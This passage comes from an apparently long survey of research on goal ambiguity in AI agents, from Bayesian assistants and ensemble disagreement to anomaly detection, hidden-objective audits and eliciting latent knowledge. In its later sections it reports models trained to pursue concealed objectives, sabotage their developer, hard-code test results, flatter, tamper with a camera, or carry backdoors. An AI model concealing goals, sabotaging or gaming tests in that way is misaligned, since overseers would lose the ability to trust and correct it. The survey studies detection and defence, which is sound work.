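*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that keeps an explicit posterior over a person's goal. In one of its two test domains, a person wants one of four coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys and open doors. The person takes a few steps and then makes an ambiguous request, such as asking for the red key when there are three red keys.

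CLIPS starts with equal probabilities for the possible goals. For each goal, it computes a joint plan for the person and the assistant, then estimates how likely the person's steps would be under that plan. A language model estimates how likely the person's instruction would be. CLIPS combines the two estimates using Bayes' rule. The assistant leaves its own actions out of this calculation, because otherwise it might treat its own inaction as evidence that the person doesn't need help.

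Over 30 problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. A version that used only the instruction managed 0.55, and one that used only the person's steps 0.31. Human judges averaged 0.67. (A perfect score is impossible, since some of the problems are ambiguous even with all the evidence.)

CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with picking one goal at random according to its probability and following the plan for that goal. They used 30 gem problems and 25 household problems, such as laying a table for an unknown number of people:

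| | Gems, expected cost | Gems, one sampled goal | Household, expected cost | Household, one sampled goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the help given that was right | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Share of the right help that it gave | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Length of plan, relative to expected cost | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Cost to the person, relative to expected cost | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

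One gem problem shows where the difference comes from. The person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 3 leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, while Door 2 leads only to the blue gem, which is more likely to be the person's goal. The assistant that minimizes expected cost opens Door 3. The one that samples a goal opens Door 2 about 66 percent of the time, and then the person can't reach the green gem. To illustrate with invented costs, suppose Door 2 costs 10 if the person wants blue and 100 if they want green, while Door 3 costs 12 in either case. With a probability of 0.66 for blue, the expected cost is 0.66 × 10 + 0.34 × 100 = 40.6 for Door 2 and 12 for Door 3.

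Minimizing expected cost is the better method, but it hides the assistant's uncertainty. An assistant that samples goals would show that uncertainty in its action probabilities, while one that minimizes expected cost consistently opens Door 3 even though its posterior is still split. An overseer would have to look at the posterior itself.

Acting on expected cost can also make a wrong posterior more harmful. In one gem problem, the person took a poor route to their goal, and CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. The expected-cost assistant confidently did the wrong thing, while the sampling assistant sometimes helped.

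CLIPS never asks a question, even when its posterior is evenly split, because its planner weighs the costs of the possible goals but does not consider actions whose only benefit is information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose adding such actions, including clarifying questions, in future work. CLIPS also ignores goals with a probability below 2 percent when it plans, to save computing time. This is reasonable with four gems but riskier with a long list of goals, where the true goal might start below the cutoff. The partners in these tests were simulated, and the human judges only rated scenes.

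### AssistanceZero and a posterior that a network has learned

CLIPS can work through every goal one by one because its largest domain has only 12. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a test with far more goals, so they used a simplified version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each block that either of them places or removes correctly earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, so the assistant can't list them.

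A neural network replaces the list. One of its outputs (called a *head*) uses the history of the game to predict how likely each type of block is at each location. Another head predicts what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions in a tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves before it picks one. In training, the assistant plays with a simulated person, and the algorithm compares the predicted house with the true one, so the network learns its posterior from examples where the goal is known.

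Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO, the algorithm that trained the CoinRun agents. PPO can easily build a house when it knows the blueprint. Without the blueprint, the standard version built nothing useful, and the best of many variants built 7.2 percent of the house. AssistanceZero built 27.0 percent and reduced the simulated person's actions from about 200 to 158. The researchers think PPO fails because it has to learn both what the goal is and how to act on it from the same noisy reward. Early in training it mostly learns that placing blocks loses points, so it stops placing them.

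Sixteen human players also tried the assistant and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too tall, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

This is good evidence for learning about the goal separately from learning how to act, at least when the goal varies between games and training reveals it afterwards. CoinRun met neither condition, since the coin was always in the same place.

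The learned posterior also generalized imperfectly. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so they added a penalty that keeps its predictions close to its earlier ones. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25.2 percent of the house with the penalty and 18.1 percent without it, although the error ranges overlap. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. If a player wanted a bridge, the head might still give high probabilities to walls and a roof, because it was trained only on houses.

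A learned posterior over goals also depends on how the person is simulated. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of human players. The two that pursued the goal as efficiently as possible predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games by five people. That sample is narrow, so the goal head might be inaccurate for a player with very different habits.

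The planner can also fail, because its search relies on a value head, which plays the same role as the CoinRun critic that predicted the most reward at the wall. An accurate posterior over goals wouldn't fully protect an agent whose value estimates were wrong in unfamiliar situations.

When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network's policy head choose the actions directly, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3 percent of the house. So the goal predictions were important in training, but the finished policy does not need them to choose actions. The policy and goal heads share most of the network, so they may usually agree, but nothing guarantees this in a new situation. The goal head could show doubt while the policy acts as if the goal were settled, or show confidence in one goal while the policy pursues another. It is therefore safer for an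 overseer who relies on the goal probabilities to keep the search running, or to check the policy's actions against them.

### Whose goal is uncertain?

All of these designs represent uncertainty about what a person wants, but not about whether the agent's own goal is to help that person. In CLIPS this is fairly harmless, because a programmer wrote the line of code that makes the assistant minimize the person's expected cost, and anyone can read it. A network that has learned to be an assistant has no such line. Its learned goal could be a proxy that matched helping in training, and it could use careful probabilities to pursue that proxy. The scheduling assistant that Shah and colleagues imagined, which had learned to book restaurants, could have an excellent posterior over Alice's taste in food and still steer her away from a video call.

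To detect this, an agent would need to estimate both what people want and what its own policy pursues. It could use Bayes' rule for both, treating a person's actions as evidence about that person's goal and its own actions as evidence about its own. Koch and colleagues did something like the second calculation from the outside when they asked which reward function best explained an agent's path. If a CoinRun agent met a coin overhead and its policy was about to run right, that would be evidence that the policy pursues the wall, while the probabilities for what people want would still be even between the coin and the wall. An agent that made this comparison before moving would have a reason to stop and ask, provided that both goals were on its list of possible goals.

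## Can several separately trained models reveal the ambiguity?

An agent that compares its behaviour with a list of goals needs somebody to write the list. An ensemble, like the one in the CoinRun follow-up, might not need a list. Its members usually differ only in their random initial settings and the order of their training examples. Each member might be fully confident, but disagreement between them would show that the data did not determine the goal. The ensemble is a rough imitation of a KWIK learner, because it has only the few hypotheses that training happens to produce.

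### Turning disagreement into a number

A common measure of disagreement among ensemble members is the entropy of their averaged probabilities minus the average of their individual entropies. Suppose five members reach a CoinRun level with the coin overhead, where the only choices are "right" and "jump". Four have learned to run right and give "right" a probability of 0.97. The fifth has learned to fetch coins and gives "right" a probability of 0.03. The average probability of "right" is 0.782, so the entropy of the averaged probabilities is 0.756 bits. Each member's own entropy is 0.194 bits, so the remaining 0.562 bits come from disagreement.

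When the agent is next to a monster that turns at random, every member might give both moves a probability of 0.5. The averaged probabilities have an entropy of 1 bit, but so do each member's own probabilities, which makes the difference zero. An ensemble can therefore distinguish doubt about the goal from unpredictability, which action confidence cannot do. But if all five members have learned to run right, the difference is also zero, wherever the coin is.

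### How likely is a member that differs?

Suppose each member independently learns the proxy goal with probability 0.95 and the intended goal otherwise. All five learn the proxy with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and the ensemble would then show no disagreement at a misplaced coin. For a 95 percent chance that at least one member learns the intended goal, the designers need 1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which requires 59 members and 59 times the compute of training one. The signal would still be weak, because on average only about three of the 59 would differ, giving a disagreement of 0.20 bits.

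Real members are not independent, because they share their data, architecture and training algorithm, and any of these may be why they learn the proxy. Suppose these shared factors make every member learn the proxy in nine tasks out of ten, and in the tenth each member learns it independently with probability 0.5. A single member still learns the proxy 95 percent of the time, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But all five learn it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.90, and adding members cannot raise the chance of disagreement above 10 percent.

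Separately trained models may not reveal the ambiguity, because ordinary training tends to settle on whichever feature is simplest and most salient, and each member of an ensemble has the same tendency (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022, *Diversify and Disambiguate*). On a small problem in which any of three inputs could predict the label, their independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three.

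They also built a harder test from photographs of birds. The training set contained only waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8 percent, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers used some labelled images from the new conditions to pick the better of the two, the score rose only to 36.0 percent, because both had learned much the same thing. The models in the CoinRun ensemble that did no better than random handover may also have been too similar.

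### Forcing the models to differ

Lee and colleagues' own method, DivDis, adds pressure to disagree. It needs a second set of examples from the new conditions, but without labels. A single network has a shared body and two or more output heads, and training pushes each head to do two things:

1. predict the labels on the training examples;
2. give answers on the unlabelled examples that are statistically independent of the other heads' answers.

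An optional third term stops a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label.

One of their benchmarks joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, zeros always come with cars and ones with trucks, so either half of the picture predicts the label. In the unlabelled set, the four combinations are equally common. If both heads use the digit, each one's answer reveals the other's, and their mutual information is 1 bit. Two heads that always give opposite answers also have 1 bit of mutual information, because both still depend on the digit, so Lee and colleagues do not simply reward opposite answers. A digit head and a vehicle head have 0 bits of mutual information and both fit the training labels, so training favours this pair.

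To choose a head, DivDis then ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. On the bird photographs, this raised accuracy on the worst combination to 82.4 percent. On the digit-and-vehicle images, DivDis scored over 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for ordinary training, and needed only one label to pick the right head.

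Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT, which trains separate models one after another. The first model gets ordinary training. The second must fit the same labels but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled examples. With two possible labels, 0 and 1, the penalty for each example is

−ln[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

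where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. If both give label 1 a probability of 0.97, the penalty is 2.84. If the second model gives it 0.03 instead, the penalty falls to 0.06.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three sets of images in which an easy feature and the intended one were perfectly correlated in training. They trained two models and counted the one that did better on validation data:

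| Training images | Easy feature | Intended feature | Ordinary model | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, unlabelled images of other categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | Colour | Shape | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit joined to clothing | Digit | Clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to vehicle | Digit | Vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

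(For the last column, the coloured-digit test used only five of the ten digits, and the ordinary model scored 27.1 percent on it.)

The ordinary models were at or near chance, so the intended feature had almost no influence on them. Yet training the same kind of network on the same data could also produce a model that used the feature. This is the best evidence so far that training another model may reveal an ambiguity that cannot be detected from one model alone.

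### What forced disagreement depends on

Both methods need unlabelled examples on which the candidate rules give different answers. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two features, D-BAT's second model will use exactly the feature that the first one ignored. The proof assumes that the unlabelled data contain combinations of the features that never occurred in training. In the bottom row of the table, accuracy fell from 73.3 to 58.0 percent when the unlabelled photographs showed animals and other objects instead of cars and trucks.

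Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the mix of combinations matters too. They varied the share of unlabelled examples on which the easy feature happens to give the right answer. D-BAT, which pushes its models to disagree on every unlabelled example, worked best when this share was zero. DivDis, which in effect pushes its models to disagree on half of them, worked best at 50 percent. Away from its best share, each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy, and both fell to chance as the share approached 100 percent. Designers who haven't noticed the ambiguity can't know this share, so they can't tell which method suits their data.

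In CoinRun, the ordinary levels would be useless as unlabelled data, because reaching the coin and reaching the wall take the same moves in all of them. Designers would need levels with the coin somewhere else, and, as with the skylines, they could then train the agent on those. An agent could gather unlabelled levels during use, but it would encounter its first misplaced coin before it had a second hypothesis.

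The network must also be able to represent the alternative. Pagliardini and colleagues criticize a related method that trains its models on top of a fixed, already trained network, because the models can't use any feature that this network has discarded. New heads attached to the late layers of the finished CoinRun policy would probably fail for this reason, so the designers would have to retrain the whole network from the raw images. Even then, a network may find some alternatives much more easily than others. Benoit and colleagues report drops of up to 20 points when they replaced the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best. By changing only the unlabelled data, they could make one architecture succeed and another fall to chance, or the reverse.

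In their experiments, using more than two models gave no meaningful gain. This is a concern for goals because at least three goals fitted the CoinRun levels, and two models might each learn a different wrong one.

Even with a good set of hypotheses, someone has to choose among them. Benoit and colleagues assumed an oracle that always picks the best one, so their results don't account for mistakes in choosing. Lee and colleagues tried choosing without new labels, using a visualization tool to show which part of a training image each head relied on. One head used the digit and the other the vehicle, so a person who knew the task could pick the vehicle head from a single image. This would be valuable for a learned goal because the person could see both readings without having to think of the ambiguity beforehand. The method is harder to use when the goals don't correspond to separate regions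 of an image.

An alarm based on forced disagreement may also go off too often. Pagliardini and colleagues trained classifiers on five categories of photograph and showed them pictures from other categories. Ordinary ensembles often gave some answer a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7 and lost less than one point of accuracy on familiar images. Lower confidence is the right response to a new kind of object. But a flexible network can nearly always find some other rule that fits its training data, and if trained to disagree, it might do so over a new background as readily as over a misplaced coin. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that if the unlabelled examples are easy to tell apart from the training examples, the second model can learn to recognize them and disagree there, without learning anything about the intended feature.

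### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong's related idea, which he calls *concept extrapolation*, is to take the concepts an agent learned in training and extend them safely to new environments. He was working on it at Aligned AI when Filan interviewed him (2022, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*). The CoinRun agent that proposed two candidate rewards came from this work. Armstrong and colleagues group their algorithm, ACE, with methods like DivDis, and they knew of nobody who had applied such methods to reinforcement learning before.

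The agent moved mainly right through the altered levels and stored the images from the first 50 time steps of each before it proposed the two rewards. After a person picked one reward, the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps. Two examples suggest that it was then pursuing the coin. In one level, the standard agent stayed at the left because of monsters between it and the right end, but the retrained agent jumped straight to the coin, which ends the level. In another, the retrained agent turned back for a coin that the standard agent left behind.

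*Fortune* brought the claim to a wider audience in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023), which attributed the breakthrough to the company. The company had applied for a patent on ACE and had recently raised $730,000 from investors. Kahn describes an algorithm that tests for itself which objective best accounts for the new data, and he gives its success rate as 72 percent. In the company's own paper, 72 percent is the success rate of the agent whose reward a person had picked, and the agent without that help reached about 65 percent. The difference matters because the altered levels came without rewards, so they could show that "coin" and "right end" are different goals but not which one the designers meant.

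Armstrong told Kahn that ACE made good progress with half as many altered levels, and that the aim was for a system to find the right objective the first time it meets something unfamiliar. A system that could do this would not need unlabelled examples, but the published test does not evaluate this ability.

### Small changes to a single model

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, look for ambiguity without training a second model. A neural network usually has many more adjustable settings than its data can pin down, so some changes to the settings leave its training error almost the same. If one of those changes would alter the network's answer to a new input, the data did not determine that answer. The method has four steps:

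1. Measure how sharply the training error rises as the settings move away from their trained values in different directions.
2. Find the m directions in which it rises most sharply, and treat all other directions as flat.
3. For each new input, calculate the gradient of the network's prediction, which shows how the prediction would respond to a small change in each setting.
4. Remove the part of the gradient that lies along the m steep directions. The length of what is left is the score.

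Madras and colleagues prove that the score is proportional to how much the prediction would vary under small random changes in the flat directions.

Consider a policy with only two settings, a and b. It moves right when

a × (direction of the coin) + b × (direction of the wall)

is positive, where each direction is +1 for right and −1 for left. On ordinary levels both directions are +1, so only the sum a + b affects training. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount is a flat direction. The gradient is simply the pair of inputs. On an ordinary level it is (1, 1), which has no component in the flat direction, and the score is 0. With the coin behind the character it is (−1, 1), which lies entirely in the flat direction, and the score is √2, or about 1.41. The alarm goes off even if a is 0 and the policy ignores the coin completely.

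A detector that reads only the policy's confidence could not do this. But in the example, the policy receives the coin's direction as an input. A network that works from images would have to compute that direction from pixels, and a small change to its parameters may not be enough to make it do so. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot replace a full ensemble, which may contain solutions that are far apart.

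They tested the method on photographs of celebrities. In one experiment, the network had to learn the label "male", and every man in the training set wore eyeglasses while nobody else did. It misclassified 3 percent of new images that kept this pattern and 98 percent of those that broke it, so it had learned to detect eyeglasses. The score then had to pick out the images that broke the pattern. A standard measure of success is the probability that a randomly chosen pattern-breaking image scores higher than a pattern-keeping one, with 0.5 being chance:

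| Label and correlated feature | Local ensemble, loss version | Local ensemble, prediction version | Low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male, eyeglasses | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Male, hat | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

(The two versions use the gradient of the training loss and of the prediction.)

The results are weak. The version of the method that did better on one label did worse on the other, and nobody could tell in advance which to use. Where the method worked, it was barely better than using low confidence as the signal. On small tabular datasets such as wine measurements, its scores did correlate with the disagreement in real ensembles of 20 networks, at between 0.50 and 0.87. So the method may approximate an ensemble fairly well, but an ensemble of ordinary members would probably have missed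 many of these images too.

### Ensembles of reward models

Chatbot developers often train a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to score new ones, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. With enough training, the chatbot finds answers that the reward model overrates, so its answers get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Each reward model in an ensemble is a guess about what people want, so disagreement among them is closer to uncertainty about the goal than disagreement among several policies is.

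Suppose five reward models give one answer the scores 9, 9, 8, 8 and 2, and give another answer 6 each. The first answer has the higher average, 7.2 against 6, but one model gives it only 2. A cautious designer could rank answers by their lowest score, which favours the second answer, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared these rules, using a larger reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. When the system picked the best-scoring of many answers, both cautious rules prevented overoptimization, while plain averaging failed if a quarter of the training labels were wrong. When the chatbot was trained with PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting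 from the original model.

Full ensembles take a lot of compute. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single reward model with three output heads did about as well as three separate models. But the heads share one body, so they also share whatever it failed to learn. Separate reward models that start from the same pretrained network could have a similar weakness. If all of them overrate the same kind of answer, their scores agree and neither cautious rule helps.

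### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Designers might combine language models from several companies to get more variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models, which may therefore make worse ensembles.

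*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much the same in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The result held without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

If forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased, averaging n of them multiplies the variance of the error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging three forecasters cuts the variance by 53 percent if the correlation is 0.2, but by only 15 percent if it is 0.77. Errors about goals might be less correlated than these errors about facts. Still, three companies' models could agree on a proxy goal because they learned from similar data, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the goal is the intended one.

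## Can a detector outside the agent see what the agent misses?

Models that learned from the same data can agree on the same proxy goal. An *outside detector* avoids some of this risk because it is separate from the policy. It may be another model, a statistical test or a person, and its job is to judge whether the policy's goal may not fit the present situation. It can read the agent's inputs, its *activations* (the numbers that the layers of its network compute), its behaviour, or the record of its training. What it reads determines which of the agent's errors it can share. In CoinRun:

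| The detector reads | What it could find | Errors it can share with the agent | Errors it need not share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | A coin in an unusual place | Not knowing which changes matter, if it learned from the same levels | Leaving the coin out of the features |
| Activations | Any trace of the coin that the network kept | Missing the coin, if the network dropped it | Keeping information but not acting on it |
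| Behaviour | The agent running past a coin | Never meeting a misplaced coin, if no test includes one | Leaving the coin out of the features |
| Training record | A coin at the right end of all 100,000 levels | Not knowing which goal the designers meant | Settling on one goal |

The ambiguity lies in the training record, but the record can't show which goal the agent learned. The agent's behaviour can, though only on levels that somebody thinks to build.

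### Probing activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads one layer of a finished network. To detect a coin behind the character, designers would:

1. collect game images and label each one by whether the coin is behind the character;
2. run the agent on the images and record the layer's activations, z;
3. find weights w and a constant b for which 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)) is close to 1 when the coin is behind and close to 0 when it isn't;
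4. check the probe on images from levels it hasn't seen.

An alarm could then go off whenever the probe detects a coin behind the character and the agent keeps running right. The probe doesn't depend on the policy's goal, so it can use information that the policy ignores. But it can't detect a coin if the network has discarded the information about it. Step 1 also requires levels with misplaced coins and a designer who already suspects that the coin's position matters.

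### Looking for unusual reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags outputs that a network produces for unusual reasons, even if nobody named the problem in advance or can describe those reasons. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers whether a network that earned high reward on average in training earned high reward on a new input for the same reasons or for a different one.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried this on models that can work in two ways. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, geography and other subjects. If the prompt named a character like Alice, the model had to answer correctly. If it named one like Bob, the model had to follow a faulty rule, which sometimes gives the right answer. One of their detectors works as follows:

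1. Take Alice's answers to easy questions as the trusted examples.
2. Record the model's activations on them, and compute their mean μ and covariance Σ.
3. For a hard question with activations x, compute the Mahalanobis distance √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
4. Flag the answer if the distance is above a threshold.

The formula divides each deviation by how much the trusted examples typically vary in that direction, so a deviation of 3 counts as 1 where they vary by 3, and a deviation of 1 counts as 10 where they vary by 0.1. The detector needs no examples of Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) had already used a version of this method on probe outputs instead of raw activations.

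An early report from the research group EleutherAI, *MAD research update*, gave an average AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But every normal prompt in that data began with "Alice" and every quirky one with "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by picking up the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names that were missing from the trusted examples. On every dataset except modular addition, scores fell, often by a lot, or stayed about the same. The earlier detectors had probably relied on the name as a proxy.

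On the harder data, the best method averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. It analysed the unlabelled test questions as a batch, so these scores don't measure how well it would catch a problem the first time it occurs. The Mistral score was still 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so the method was not just detecting wrong answers. For Llama, every average on the non-arithmetic datasets was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* links the weaker results to Llama's activations, which differ less between Alice and Bob than Mistral's do.

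The researchers also tried a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. A similar probe had worked well in earlier research on language models with planted triggers for bad behaviour. Here it was much less accurate, perhaps because Bob follows a faulty rule and is not trying to deceive anyone. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that methods that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to an answer did not consistently beat methods that use only activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a gap in current tools, which can identify which features are active in a network but not which mechanisms.

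A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one case in 1,000 is an anomaly, and the detector catches 80 percent of anomalies but also flags 5 percent of normal cases. Then only about one alarm in 63 is real.

A detector like this would probably not flag anything in CoinRun. The agent runs right on ordinary levels because running right earned reward, and it runs right for the same reason when the coin is misplaced, so nothing unusual happens inside it. The method suits a network that usually works in one way and occasionally in another, but a misgeneralized agent may have worked in the same wrong way all along.

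Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a different test that may suit goal ambiguity better. They make many small random changes to a trained network's settings, favouring changes that keep it accurate on a trusted set. After each change, they record the network's error on the trusted examples and on a new input, treating the network's original answer to that input as correct. If the errors rise and fall together, the answer depends on the same settings as the trusted behaviour. They flag the input if the correlation is low.

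The earlier policy with two settings, a and b, moves right when a × (direction of the coin) + b × (direction of the wall) is positive. Its error depends on a + b on ordinary levels and on b − a when the coin is behind the character. Random changes to a and b make these two quantities vary roughly independently, so the correlation is about 0 and the alarm goes off. As with local ensembles, this works only if small changes can make the network respond to the coin.

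Keenan and colleagues mostly tested their method on *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers planted in a network to change its behaviour. Across seven kinds of backdoor and four image datasets, it averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, against 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor. They call their evidence on unfamiliar inputs preliminary, and they did not test goals a network had learned by itself.

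### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

A more open-ended approach is to investigate a finished model and try to work out its goal. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to give the kinds of answers that reward models overrate, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who had not been told the objective then investigated the model, and three identified it.

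Some of the teams' evidence came from inside the network, where they could use sparse autoencoders to break activations down into many separate features, often with a recognizable meaning, and see which became active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because that text may contain information the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

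A team that knows the answer can't play again, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the people with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised this to 42 percent. The training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so these success rates may be unrepresentative.

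In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the game to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, using two ways of planting each one and two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent built on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised the rate to 58.0 percent.

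Interpretability tools helped less. On the type of model where they were most useful, they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the hardest type, the average across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise reports that tools such as *activation oracles* (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words) give auditing agents no clear gains.

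An auditor can see the evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis. One model in AuditBench cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditing agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Auditors rarely found this through ordinary chat, because they had to think of claiming to work at Anthropic. When a tool had the model write users' messages, it produced users who said they were from Anthropic, and agents with this tool found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor studying a CoinRun agent's behaviour would face the same difficulty, because they would have to think of moving the coin.

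These games may also be easier than real audits, because a planted behaviour comes from brief training on one theme. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models using seven training methods, and matched the models for how strongly they showed each quirk. The success of four interpretability tools depended heavily on the training method. Mixing the quirk into a late stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a model might acquire one naturally, often made it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation between how realistic such a model is and how easily auditors can investigate it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

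A test of Anthropic's production auditing methods gave one encouraging result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent use these methods to audit five models. The auditors identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, so this was a fairly easy test.

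Planted behaviours may also differ from a misgeneralized goal in what a detector could find inside the model. Many models in AuditBench readily confessed to their planted behaviours before they were trained not to, which suggests that they represented their own behaviour. The CoinRun agent may contain only a habit of moving right.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Sometimes a model represents information that its overseers need, and the problem is getting it out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that footage correctly, the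 predictor must account for the tampering, so it has information that the people watching don't.

The obvious remedy is to attach a *reporter* to the predictor, an extra output head that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But at least two reporters would get every training question right: a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, and a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people made even one mistake in the training answers, the simulator would fit the data better.

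So a detector trained on people's answers can have an ambiguous goal of its own. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the translator rather than the simulator, because the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs. But they are looking for a method with no plausible way to fail, and the simulator is a plausible failure, so they rule this one out.

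### What the 2026 impossibility result assumes

Friedl and colleagues stated this argument mathematically. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if both have exactly the same set of best policies in every training condition. Ordinary CoinRun levels are ambiguous between reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

Their lemma, that training in such an environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal, has a short proof. On ordinary levels, an agent that always heads for the wall by the best route is also optimal for reaching the coin, so it is one of the agents that training may produce.

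The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that training is indifferent between this agent and one that heads for the coin. Indifference is defined to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce either one. The lemma would not apply to developers who had good evidence that their algorithm favors coins over walls. Some of the theorems about honest answers also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, or that the agent's decision affects nothing except its own score. The second of these assumptions is false in a game, where each move changes what the agent sees next, but the lemma does not depend on it.

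The result therefore leaves designers several options. They can remove the ambiguity by adding conditions where the goals call for different behaviour. They can also use feedback that depends on more than behaviour, since the impossibility covers only training that judges an agent by what it does. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a source of such feedback. The lemma also allows a detector to report that the data fit two goals, as a KWIK learner does when both goals are on its list.

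### A separate Bayesian guardrail
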